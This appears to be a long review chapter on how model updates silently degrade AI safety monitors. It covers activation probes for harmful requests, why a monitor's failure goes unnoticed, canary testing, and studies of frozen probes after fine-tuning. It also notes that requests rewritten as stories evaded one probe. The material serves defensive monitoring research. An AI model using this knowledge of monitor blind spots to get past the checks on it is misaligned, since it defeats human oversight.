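A chart reveals little when the old and new rules rarely disagree. Suppose that under its original rule `idle` is true for 30% of the day, and that 200 times a day the scheduler takes one second to start the next waiting job. Under the shortened rule, the flag is also true during those 200 seconds. Its share of the day rises from 30.0% to 30.2%, too small a change to see on a chart. Yet the watchdog, which reads the flag once a minute, has a 1 in 60 chance of reading it during each gap, and would very probably shut the machine down wrongly on the first day.

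A comparison run gives the old and new versions the same inputs and finds differences that an average hides. Here, replaying a recorded day would produce 200 disagreements, all at times when no job was running and jobs were waiting. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, which is why *DiffTestGen* (2026) calls it especially useful where no independent standard of correctness is available.

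Finding the source of a difference also helps. *Who Broke Me?*, by Chen and colleagues, presents a repair tool that runs a failing test under both versions of a library and records every call to the library. In the paper's example, a date function returns "2026-08-11" under the old version and "11/08/2026" under the new one, so the output of a later function that prints the date also differs. The tool picks the earlier call as the probable cause. Reading the library's changed code would be a poor substitute, because the median change between versions was 115,866 lines across the paper's 100 test cases.

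Teams that cannot keep old versions running can store those versions' outputs instead. *Treating Run-time Execution History as a First-Class Citizen* (2026) proposes saving a record of observed behaviour with every version of the code, so that a query can find changes that left the tests unchanged but altered the program's behaviour. For 100 successive changes to a Python date library, the records took up about 131 MiB and the query ran in less than half a second. The prototype shows the idea is feasible, but nobody has yet measured how many real faults it would find.

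A comparison run cannot distinguish an intended difference from a harmful one. The developer who shortened the rule for `idle` would look at the 200 disagreements and see the change they wanted. Only someone who knew about the watchdog would recognize a problem, so comparison runs are most useful together with a registry that names the people who should see the results. They also cover only the recorded inputs, so if no jobs had waited that day, the list of disagreements would be empty.

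Staged release uses live inputs instead. The team installs the update on a small share of its machines, compares them with the rest, and continues only if nothing looks wrong. This limits the damage, but a small stage may never encounter a rare condition. If the two rules give different results for one request in 100,000 and the first stage handles 10,000 requests, there is about a 90% chance that none of those requests will show the difference. Staging also runs two versions side by side, which is dangerous if the same signal means different things in each. Protocol Buffers' *Proto Best Practices* warns that teams should expect this overlap even without staging, because clients and servers never update at exactly the same moment and either may be rolled back.

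### A monitor's normal output is silence

If a program prints a wrong invoice, customers will notice. But a monitor for rare events usually produces no output, which is also what happens when it stops working.

Many monitors raise false alarms all the time, so operators may not notice from the number of alarms that a monitor has stopped catching most harmful requests. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update reduces its detection rate from 90% to 10% and leaves the false-positive rate unchanged, the expected number of daily alarms falls from 10,089 to 10,009, a drop of less than 1%.

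| Alarms per day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| From the 999,900 harmless requests | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| From the 100 harmful requests | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 10,089 | 10,009 |

The monitor now misses 90 harmful requests a day instead of 10, but the daily total has fallen by only 80, or 0.8%. Even with constant traffic, chance alone would move a total of this size by about 100 in either direction (one standard deviation, roughly the square root of 10,000), and real traffic adds more variation. A fall in the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.992% would lower the total by the same amount, so an operator who noticed the drop might mistake it for an improvement.

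The count is more useful for detecting other failures. If the update had halved the false-positive rate, the total would have dropped to about 5,090, which any chart would show. Reviewing a sample of alarms by hand can reveal more than the count. If reviewers check 200 alarms a day, they should confirm about 12 harmful requests a week before the update and one or two afterwards. However, this drop could also occur because fewer people are sending harmful requests. The reviewers cannot rule this out because they see only what the monitor flagged.

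A heartbeat is the simplest way to detect that a monitor has stopped reporting. The monitor sends a short message at fixed intervals, and a separate program raises an alarm if one fails to arrive. This catches a monitor that has crashed or lost its network connection. An alert on missing data detects a loss of input. If the monitor normally reads a million activations a day and today has read none, or half as many, someone should investigate.

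Neither heartbeats nor input checks would react to semantic drift. A monitor with a 10% detection rate still sends its heartbeat every minute and reads a million valid inputs. Heartbeats can even create false confidence if people think a green light on a dashboard means that a process works, when it shows only that the process is running. The light is then itself an internal signal that people misinterpret.

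Operators can test whether a monitor still detects anything by inserting known-bad cases into the normal stream and counting how many it flags. For monitors that read language models, these cases are canary prompts. In the example above, ten inserted cases a day would be enough. The monitor should flag about nine of them before the update and one after it. A monitor with a 10% detection rate would flag five or more of the ten only about once in 600 days. False alarms make up most of the total flags, but they do not affect this count because the operator knows which requests were inserted.

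The inserted test cases have to follow the same path as real requests, because a test that calls the monitor directly would miss a fault in the component that passes requests to it. The cases test only the kinds of harm they contain, so a monitor can keep flagging ten familiar examples after it has lost the ability to recognize anything else. Operators also have to remove the cases from reports and keep them from triggering real consequences, such as blocking an account.

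### Which practices would have stopped Knight's flag

Several of these practices would have missed the reused trading flag. A consumer registry would have listed SMARS, which Knight's developers already knew about, but probably not its eight individual servers. Heartbeats would have shown all eight servers running. A comparison of the old and new code would have shown that they handled a "yes" differently, but Knight intended that difference. A contract test in the build process would have run against the new code and passed.

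The same methods could have worked if Knight had applied them to each live server. Before the market opened, Knight could have disconnected the exchanges and sent a test order marked "yes" through each of the eight servers. The eighth would have produced a stream of child orders, and the others none. Version numbers could also have helped, but only if another component had withheld "yes" orders from any server that reported an old version. Knight did install the code in stages, but the early stages never tested the flag because the retail program had not yet begun. Starting the program with a handful of orders would have limited the losses, although any order that reached the eighth server would have gone on trading until somebody stopped it.

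Using a new flag for the retail program would have been the easiest practice and the most reliable. *Proto Best Practices* advises against reusing a number and mentions the danger of "old code in another server", which was Knight's situation. A new flag would not have started Power Peg on the eighth server. That server would presumably have rejected the retail orders or handled them as ordinary ones, which might have annoyed some customers. The new flag would also have prevented the problem during the attempted repair, because the older software on the other seven servers would not have recognized it either.

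## How safety monitors read a model's activations, and what an update does to the score

Knight could have avoided its loss by giving the retail program a new flag. A developer who fine-tunes a language model can't do the same, because nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in an activation. After fine-tuning, the same positions at the same layer hold different values, and a frozen probe still multiplies them by its old weights. Whether this does any harm depends mostly on which direction the values move.

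### Why developers read activations

The main reason to use a probe is its low cost. A developer can instead screen requests with a second language model, but that model has to process the whole text again. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to screen requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost. A probe avoids most of this expense because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed in order to reply. In the paper's tests on requests for help with biological weapons, linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

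According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as a separate classifier, needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. Probes also add information. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and averaging the probe's score with a classifier's blocked more attacks than using either alone.

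Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the same system, adds that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. But in Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite requests for cyberattacks as stories, and the probe they selected missed 42% of them. Anthropic's claim also concerns only people who can change nothing but the prompt, whereas an update changes the representations directly.

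### What developers report about deployment and retraining

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. The probes read a layer halfway through the model, and the final training set had 3,175 examples. The researchers chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of errors on a validation set separate from the training and test prompts. False alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

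They do not discuss retraining the probe or resetting its threshold for a new version of Gemini. They recommend saving activations to disk so that developers can try many probe designs quickly. But saved activations are specific to the model that produced them, so a new version would require a new set even if the labelled prompts stayed the same.

Anthropic's system uses a linear probe to score every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model is still writing. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

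They call this a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores real requests without acting on the results. But Anthropic's blog post describes the same month simply as "deployment" and the 0.05% as a refusal rate, so it is unclear whether the probe had refused any real user's request by then.

The production probe reads Sonnet 4.5, while the probe in the paper's earlier experiments read Sonnet 4, so the researchers presumably trained a new one. In describing the production system, they do not mention this step or say what will happen to the probe when another model replaces Sonnet 4.5. The blog post does not mention retraining either, and neither do Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who treat their probes as research and say that developers would have to test them against adaptive attackers before deploying them.

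None of these accounts shows a developer leaving a probe frozen through an update. Shire and Kim call the frozen probe an assumption of their study and make no claim about any deployed system. A company that trains both the model and the probe can refit the probe before each release with only a few thousand examples. The assumption is more plausible for outsiders, such as the auditors Tsatsos has in mind, who would otherwise have to collect labelled prompts, extract activations and refit the probe for every successor model.

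### Only movement along the probe's weights changes the score

Recall that a linear probe's score is s = w · h + b, writing h for the activation, and that the monitor raises an alarm when s reaches the threshold T. Suppose an update moves the activation for some prompt from h to h + d. The new score is w · (h + d) + b, so the score changes by

w · d = |w| |d| cos φ

where |w| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors and φ is the angle between them. If d is perpendicular to w, then cos φ is zero and the score does not change, however far the activation has moved.

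Suppose, in two dimensions, that w = (2, 0) and b = −1. The activation (1, 5) then scores 1. An update that moves it to (1, 50) leaves the score at 1, but a much smaller move to (1.5, 5) raises the score to 2.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and in such a space almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. For 4,096 dimensions, Shire and Kim calculate that a random direction has an average cosine with w of about 0.012, ignoring the sign. An update can still affect a probe, because it can move activations a long way and its direction need not be random.

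Two of their LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, each only 25 training steps long, show the difference between how far an update moves activations and how far it moves them along w, the direction that affects the score. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, moved the average harmless activation by 28.9 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of the individual activation numbers. The cosine between this movement and w was about 0.001 in absolute value, so the activation moved roughly 0.04 units along w. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety examples, moved it by 51.2 units with a cosine of 0.041, or about 2.1 units along w. The PKU-SafeRLHF movement was less than twice as long overall but some 50 times as long along w.

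A frozen probe usually includes more than w and b. Shire and Kim, like Tsatsos, first subtract a mean from each number in the activation and divide by a standard deviation, both taken from the old model. If a number hardly varied before the update, its standard deviation is small, so even a slight change in that number can change the score noticeably.

Some production probes are nonlinear. The one that Kramár and colleagues selected passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. This probe has no single w, because the direction that affects the score varies from one activation to another. An update can still shift or spread out its scores, but the geometry of rotation described below applies only to linear probes.

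### A worked example

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the scores of harmful prompts follow one with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The operator has set T to 2.33. Write m₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, m₁ and σ₁ for those of the harmful scores, and Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Then

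false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − m₀) / σ₀)

true-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − m₁) / σ₁)

AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²))

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful score is higher than a random harmless one. The formula follows because the harmful score minus the harmless one is normally distributed, with mean m₁ − m₀ and variance σ₀² + σ₁². AUROC doesn't depend on T, although both error rates do.

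| Effect of the update | Harmless mean, SD | Harmful mean, SD | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 1 | −1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Harmless scores spread out | 0, 1.5 | 3, 1 | 6% | 75% | 0.952 |
| All scores are multiplied by 1.5 | 0, 1.5 | 4.5, 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.983 |
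| The separating direction rotates by 30° | 0, 1 | 2.6, 1 | 1% | 61% | 0.967 |
| The distinction disappears | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.5 |

An update that shifts every activation by the same vector d changes every score by w · d. If scores rise by 1, the monitor fails closed and raises nine times as many false alarms, although it also catches more harmful prompts. If scores fall by 1, it fails open and its detection rate halves. AUROC stays at 0.983 in both cases because the distance between the means has not changed.

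Much smaller shifts cross the cutoffs that Shire and Kim use for failing open and closed. With a 1% target, a rise of about 0.27 standard deviations doubles the false-positive rate, and a fall of about 0.25 halves it. With a 5% target, the rate doubles only after a rise of about 0.36. The threshold for a lower rate lies further out in the tail, where the same shift changes the share of scores above the threshold by a larger factor.

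Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates, so they use a measure that concentrates on that range. They plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, and measure the area under the curve. This measure is better for comparing probes, but like ordinary AUROC it ignores the threshold in use, so it doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount.

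**Change of spread.** When only the harmless scores spread out, more of them reach T. Their mean stays at 0, so an operator who charts the average score would see no change. AUROC falls to 0.952 because the two distributions overlap more. If the update instead multiplies every score by 1.5, the false-positive rate rises by the same amount, but AUROC doesn't change because the scores keep their order.

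Real scores are seldom exactly normal, particularly in the tail. To avoid depending on that assumption, Shire and Kim adjust the observed old scores to match the new mean and spread:

modelled score = new mean + (old score − old mean) × (new spread / old spread)

The expected false-positive rate is then the share of modelled scores at or above T. If the mean of the scores for harmless prompts moves from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, a prompt that used to score 1.6 now scores 0.5 + 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.42 and raises an alarm. This calculation can explain a change in the error rate only after the update, because it uses the mean and standard deviation from the updated system.

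**Loss of separation.** An update may also bring the harmful activations closer to the harmless ones. If the two distributions become identical, AUROC is 0.5 and the monitor flags 1% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. The false-positive rate is on target, so an operator who checks only harmless prompts would conclude that the monitor was working properly.

The loss may affect just one kind of harm. Suppose a tenth of the harmful prompts concern one subject, and after the update their scores are distributed like those of harmless prompts. Detection on that subject drops from 75% to 1%. But the overall detection rate falls only to about 67%, and AUROC only to 0.935, because the other nine-tenths score as before.

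A new threshold helps more in some of these cases than in others. After the scores rise by 1, setting T to 3.33 restores the original 1% false positive rate and 75% detection rate exactly. After the harmless scores spread out, T has to rise to about 3.5 to bring false positives back to 1%, and detection falls to 31%. When the scores no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, every threshold flags the same share of both. Shire and Kim cite a demonstration by Varshney that fits this pattern. On constructed scores, resetting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift, but less than half of what was lost when the signal itself became weaker.

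### Rotation of the separating direction

After an update, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts can stay just as far apart but differ in another direction. In two dimensions, let the average harmless activation be (0, 0) and the average harmful one (3, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives them scores of 0 and 3. Suppose the update turns the line between them by 30°, moving the harmful average to about (2.6, 1.5). It is still 3 units from the harmless average, but its score falls from 3 to 2.6 because the 1.5 units perpendicular to w don't affect the score.

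For a rotation by an angle θ, the frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. Applied to the worked example, with the harmless average fixed, this gives:

| Angle | Share kept | True-positive rate at T | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 75% | 0.983 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 61% | 0.967 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 42% | 0.933 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 20% | 0.856 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1% | 0.500 |

The cosine falls slowly at first, so a moderate rotation does little harm to the ranking. A 30° rotation lowers AUROC by less than 0.02, but at the threshold, the monitor misses 39% of harmful prompts instead of 25%. The error rates also depend on the point around which the activations rotate. If that point is midway between the two averages, the same 30° rotation gives the same AUROC, but the monitor misses 32% of harmful prompts and has a false positive rate of 1.7%.

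The frozen probe's scores alone cannot show whether an update rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless activations or moved the two groups closer together. A 60° rotation halves the distance between the mean scores, and so does moving the harmful activations halfway towards the harmless ones. Refitting the probe would show which had happened, because it would recover the full separation after a rotation but would recover nothing more if the groups had moved closer together.

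Tsatsos presents cos θ as the share of its separation that a transferred probe would keep if rotation were the only cause of loss. This holds only if w points along the line between the two averages, but a fitted probe's weights also depend on how the activations vary around those averages. If one measures separation in standard deviations, as a detection rate requires, the activations must also vary equally along w and along the new direction. When they vary less along w, the probe keeps more than cos θ. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of their separation, more than the estimated 82% to 86%.

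### What a changed score does in a two-stage monitor

In Anthropic's design, an exchange that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the second classifier, so that classifier cannot catch harmful exchanges the probe misses, however accurate it is. If the probe in the worked example were the first stage, a fall of 1 in all scores would raise the share of harmful exchanges that skip the second check from 25% to 63%.

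A rise of 1 in the probe's score would be less dangerous. It would send 9.2% of harmless exchanges to the second classifier instead of 1%, which would mainly use more computation. But the probe also supplies 55% of the final score, so that score would rise by 0.55 for every escalated exchange, and the system would refuse some harmless requests that it used to allow.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds in their version. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model classifies only the prompts in between. If scores rise, a harmless prompt can cross the upper threshold, and the probe will flag it without the language model checking it.

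## Whether a frozen probe still ranks harmful above harmless after an update

If an update only shifts a probe's scores, the owner can set a new threshold, but no threshold will help if harmful prompts no longer score above harmless ones. Researchers who tested this on real updates in 2026 got conflicting results. Duan found that fine-tuning often damages a frozen probe's ranking, while Tsatsos found almost no damage, even after fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of texts.

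### Duan's benchmark

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then applied 12 updates. Five were quantization methods, three of them for Qwen only. Six came from three LoRA fine-tunes: one on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests and one on removing personal data from text. Duan tested each fine-tune with the added matrices kept separate and again with them merged. The last update was a QLoRA fine-tune for safety.

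Each probe read the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, on different random samples of the training prompts. A cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and sample, and Duan completed 2,520 cells.

A cell counts as a big drop if its AUROC on the same test prompts falls by at least 0.05 after the update. Duan treats a probe as unusable if its AUROC ends up below 0.70. Both cutoffs were set before the full run.

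| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

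At any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of big drops stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Merging the LoRA matrices made almost no difference, and nearly the same cells failed either way, so the damage comes from the training and not from how the operator runs the fine-tuned model.

Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging condition, but the evidence for this comparison is weaker. The only QLoRA fine-tune was for safety, while the LoRA figures average over safety, privacy and general training. Safety training caused most of the damage to probes for harmful requests, so it may account for part of QLoRA's higher rate.

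The monitored property mattered a great deal. The next table includes all 12 updates, quantization among them.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at a 1% false-positive rate | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in the prompt | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 20.9% |
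| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 7.9% |

The refusal monitor separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The high-stakes monitor uses prompts that Duan built from templates, so its rate is weak evidence about real traffic.

For harmful requests, detection fell by 10 points although AUROC fell by only 0.024. The detection figures are imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to one or two prompts.

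Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-data probes did worst. First, the presence of a phone number, for example, in otherwise similar text is a narrow property, and it may lie in directions where activations vary little and that training easily displaces. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning conditions taught the model to handle personal data differently. Duan tests neither explanation. The refusal probes remained the most stable even though the safety fine-tunes trained refusal, so training on a behaviour doesn't always spoil its probe.

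The 1,680 fine-tuned cells are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only eight training runs, four per model, and the five probes at each layer share most of their training prompts. Duan repeated the safety run with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024. A single unusual run therefore can't explain the result, but that variation is large compared with the median loss of 0.037.

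### Moved or erased

Duan refitted the probe on the updated model's activations in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. In most of these cells, then, the signal must have survived in a direction that the old probe's weights no longer matched. Duan's label-free repairs, which map new activations back to the old ones, also support this interpretation.

A refit shows only that the labels are still readable. The new probe may use a different feature that happens to correlate with the labels, as the probes for true statements apparently did. Because the result is a median over 42 cells, the signal may also have disappeared in a few of them.

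According to Duan, the two types of update have different effects because quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint and can rotate the activations even when it trains few parameters. This seems plausible, but the study measured where probes fail, not which directions moved.

### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos began with four base models, trained only to continue text, with between 7 and 32 billion weights. Each had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from the base model using 800,000 texts produced with its stronger model R1.

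The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For instance, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt absent from its training. Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction, the line from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one, had rotated in each successor.

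| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUROC on the base model | Frozen probe on the successor | Refit on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
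| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. None of these losses is close to Duan's cutoff, although the samples are small. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the test rounds share most of their training prompts. The agreement across four model families is better evidence than any single result.

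The rotation did not predict the loss, partly because some of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, and partly because a moderate rotation changes AUROC only slightly.

Harmful and harmless inputs were also easier to separate in the successors than in their base models, which hid some of the damage. On the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, the frozen probe scored 0.926, which was 0.027 above the base model's 0.899 but 0.025 below the 0.951 that a refit reached. Even the shortfall against a refit doesn't consistently grow with the angle of rotation. It was 0.025 here after a rotation of 17.4°, but only 0.006 on the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 34.9°.

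Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt was long or began with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, so a 30° rotation of the harmfulness direction is not a sign that training affected safety in particular.

A stable ranking is less useful if the probe was partly detecting the wrong thing. On XSTest, the probes clearly beat the best text-only classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.728. On OR-Bench, that classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous. An update doesn't change a prompt's wording, so a probe that relies on alarming words may keep its ranking after an update more easily than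 one that detects harm, though Tsatsos did not test this.

### One stage of training at a time

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for successful ones. *Fighting the drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission, tests frozen probes across these stages in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and compares them with probes refitted at each stage. According to Shire and Kim's description of the paper, most of the gap between the frozen and refitted probes appears after the supervised stage.

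This kind of gap can appear even when the frozen probe gets no worse, as happened on Tsatsos's Qwen2.5-14B chat model, so the submission doesn't necessarily contradict Tsatsos. *The base case*, another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, follows probes through the training of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B and reports that the probes' rankings persist.

Work on other properties also suggests that the supervised stage makes the largest difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fits probes that detect whether a model represents that it is being evaluated. In Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion weights, the probe directions after the supervised, preference and final stages are almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's direction is only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output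 Across Training* (2026) finds that probe accuracy on OLMo-2-7B rises from 0.787 to 0.953 at the supervised stage and then levels off.

If this pattern is general, a probe trained on a base model is most at risk at the first update, and later stages should affect it little. Tsatsos's preliminary check of models trained by reinforcement learning alone is consistent with this. Their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation, and Tsatsos excluded them because they had changed too little to test anything. However, the stage comparisons use public checkpoints, and the stages differ in data and length as well as method, so the comparisons can't show that supervised training is inherently more disruptive.

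### A collapse in simulation

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a model's embeddings, which were last-token activations scaled to length 1. They then changed the embeddings artificially, without updating the model, and left the classifier alone. Its AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50 once the size of the change, σ, reached 0.02. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

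Random drift with σ = 0.02 turns the smaller embeddings by about 31°. The drift formula adds noise with standard deviation σ to each of their 896 coordinates, so the added vector is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6 long, while the embedding has length 1. The paper gives the turn as about 1°, which would make the classifier extremely fragile.

Tsatsos measured rotations of this size with hardly any loss, but in that case the activations for safe and unsafe prompts moved in a coordinated way. The simulation gives each prompt its own random shift, which mixes the two groups. Refitting the probe could not fully repair this damage, but it repaired nearly all of the damage in Duan's case, so real fine-tuning probably doesn't resemble random noise.

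Another simulated change adds the same vector to every embedding. This should shift all scores by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost intact, yet Sahoo and colleagues report that AUROC also fell to about chance. The experiment may not have done what the paper describes. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may move embeddings differently. The study is best read as showing that a broken classifier can remain confident, and it does not estimate how often updates break one.

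Sahoo and colleagues also report that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% less separable in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. The instruction-tuned model had 4 billion weights and the base model 0.6 billion, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with that of training. Most other evidence suggests the opposite. Tsatsos's refitted probes did better on all eight successors than on the base models, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) finds that probes for true statements make fewer errors on OLMo-3's post-trained versions than on its base version, regardless of how many labels the probes are trained on.

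### Why the studies disagree

Apart from the simulation, the main conflict is between Duan and Tsatsos. In a third set of measurements, Shire and Kim tested frozen probes for harmful prompts on 16 public updates, two of them with a second set of prompts. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 at the layer they had chosen, and none of the probes had failed by Duan's criteria.

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
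|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Quantization and small fine-tunes of chat models | Distilled and chat versions of base models | Public releases and training stages |
| Tokens the probe reads | The last one, in chat format | The last eight of the raw text, averaged | All of the prompt or user's message, averaged |
| Layers | Six fixed layers, all counted | The best on the training prompts | The best on the old model |
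| Training prompts per probe | Up to about 600 | About 400 | 3,200 |
| Change in AUROC | Median of −0.037 after LoRA | −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest | At most 0.0058 either way |

The monitored property, which Duan varied directly, explains part of the conflict. Duan trained the refusal probes, the most stable in that study, on XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used, and their median loss of 0.005 is close to Tsatsos's results. But the property can't be the whole explanation, because Duan's probes for harmful requests and 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 tests used prompts from the same collection, WildGuardMix. Duan found large drops in 36% of cells, while Shire and Kim found none.

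**Token position.** A chat format adds marker tokens after the user's text, and Duan's probes read one of these tokens. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites earlier work that found much of the effect of chat fine-tuning at these tokens. Laubrock's own probes detected whether a person or an AI had written a German text. They transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read the text itself, but only partly when they read the last position.

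When Shire and Kim reran their tests at the last token, AUROC fell by as much as 0.048 for the supervised stage of OLMo-2, whereas it had risen by 0.003 when they averaged over the user's message. The difference can't be attributed to token position alone, because they also chose the layer and regularization again for the rerun, and the model's input changed from raw text to chat format at the same stage. Duan tested probes that read the model's response, and these lost more than probes on the prompt (0.082 against 0.030 in 12 cells). The loss therefore isn't confined to the last prompt token, but this result doesn't show how probes that average over the user's words would have performed.

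Duan counted all six layers, including some that a developer would probably not choose. Shire and Kim found falls of up to 0.106 at layers other than the one they chose, but only two of the 156 combinations of update and layer in their first group met Duan's criteria for failure. Including poor layers could have made Duan's results somewhat worse, but it can hardly account for a 43% failure rate.

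Regularization shrinks a probe's weights during training. When it is weak, a probe can give large weights to small details of the activations, which an update may easily disturb. When Shire and Kim switched from the strong regularization they had selected to a weaker, common default, the largest fall at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. Tsatsos used the same default and saw almost no loss, so weak regularization alone isn't enough to ruin a probe.

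**Size of the update.** Small fine-tunes did more damage than full releases in these results, though one might expect the opposite. Duan's probes also started from chat models, which should have put them past the most disruptive stage. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA for 25, 100 and 400 steps. The data did not support their prediction that longer training would lower AUROC further. Their median loss was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's. Small fine-tunes can do more damage elsewhere. According to Shire and Kim, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports average losses of 5 to 10 points after LoRA training on as few as 256 examples.

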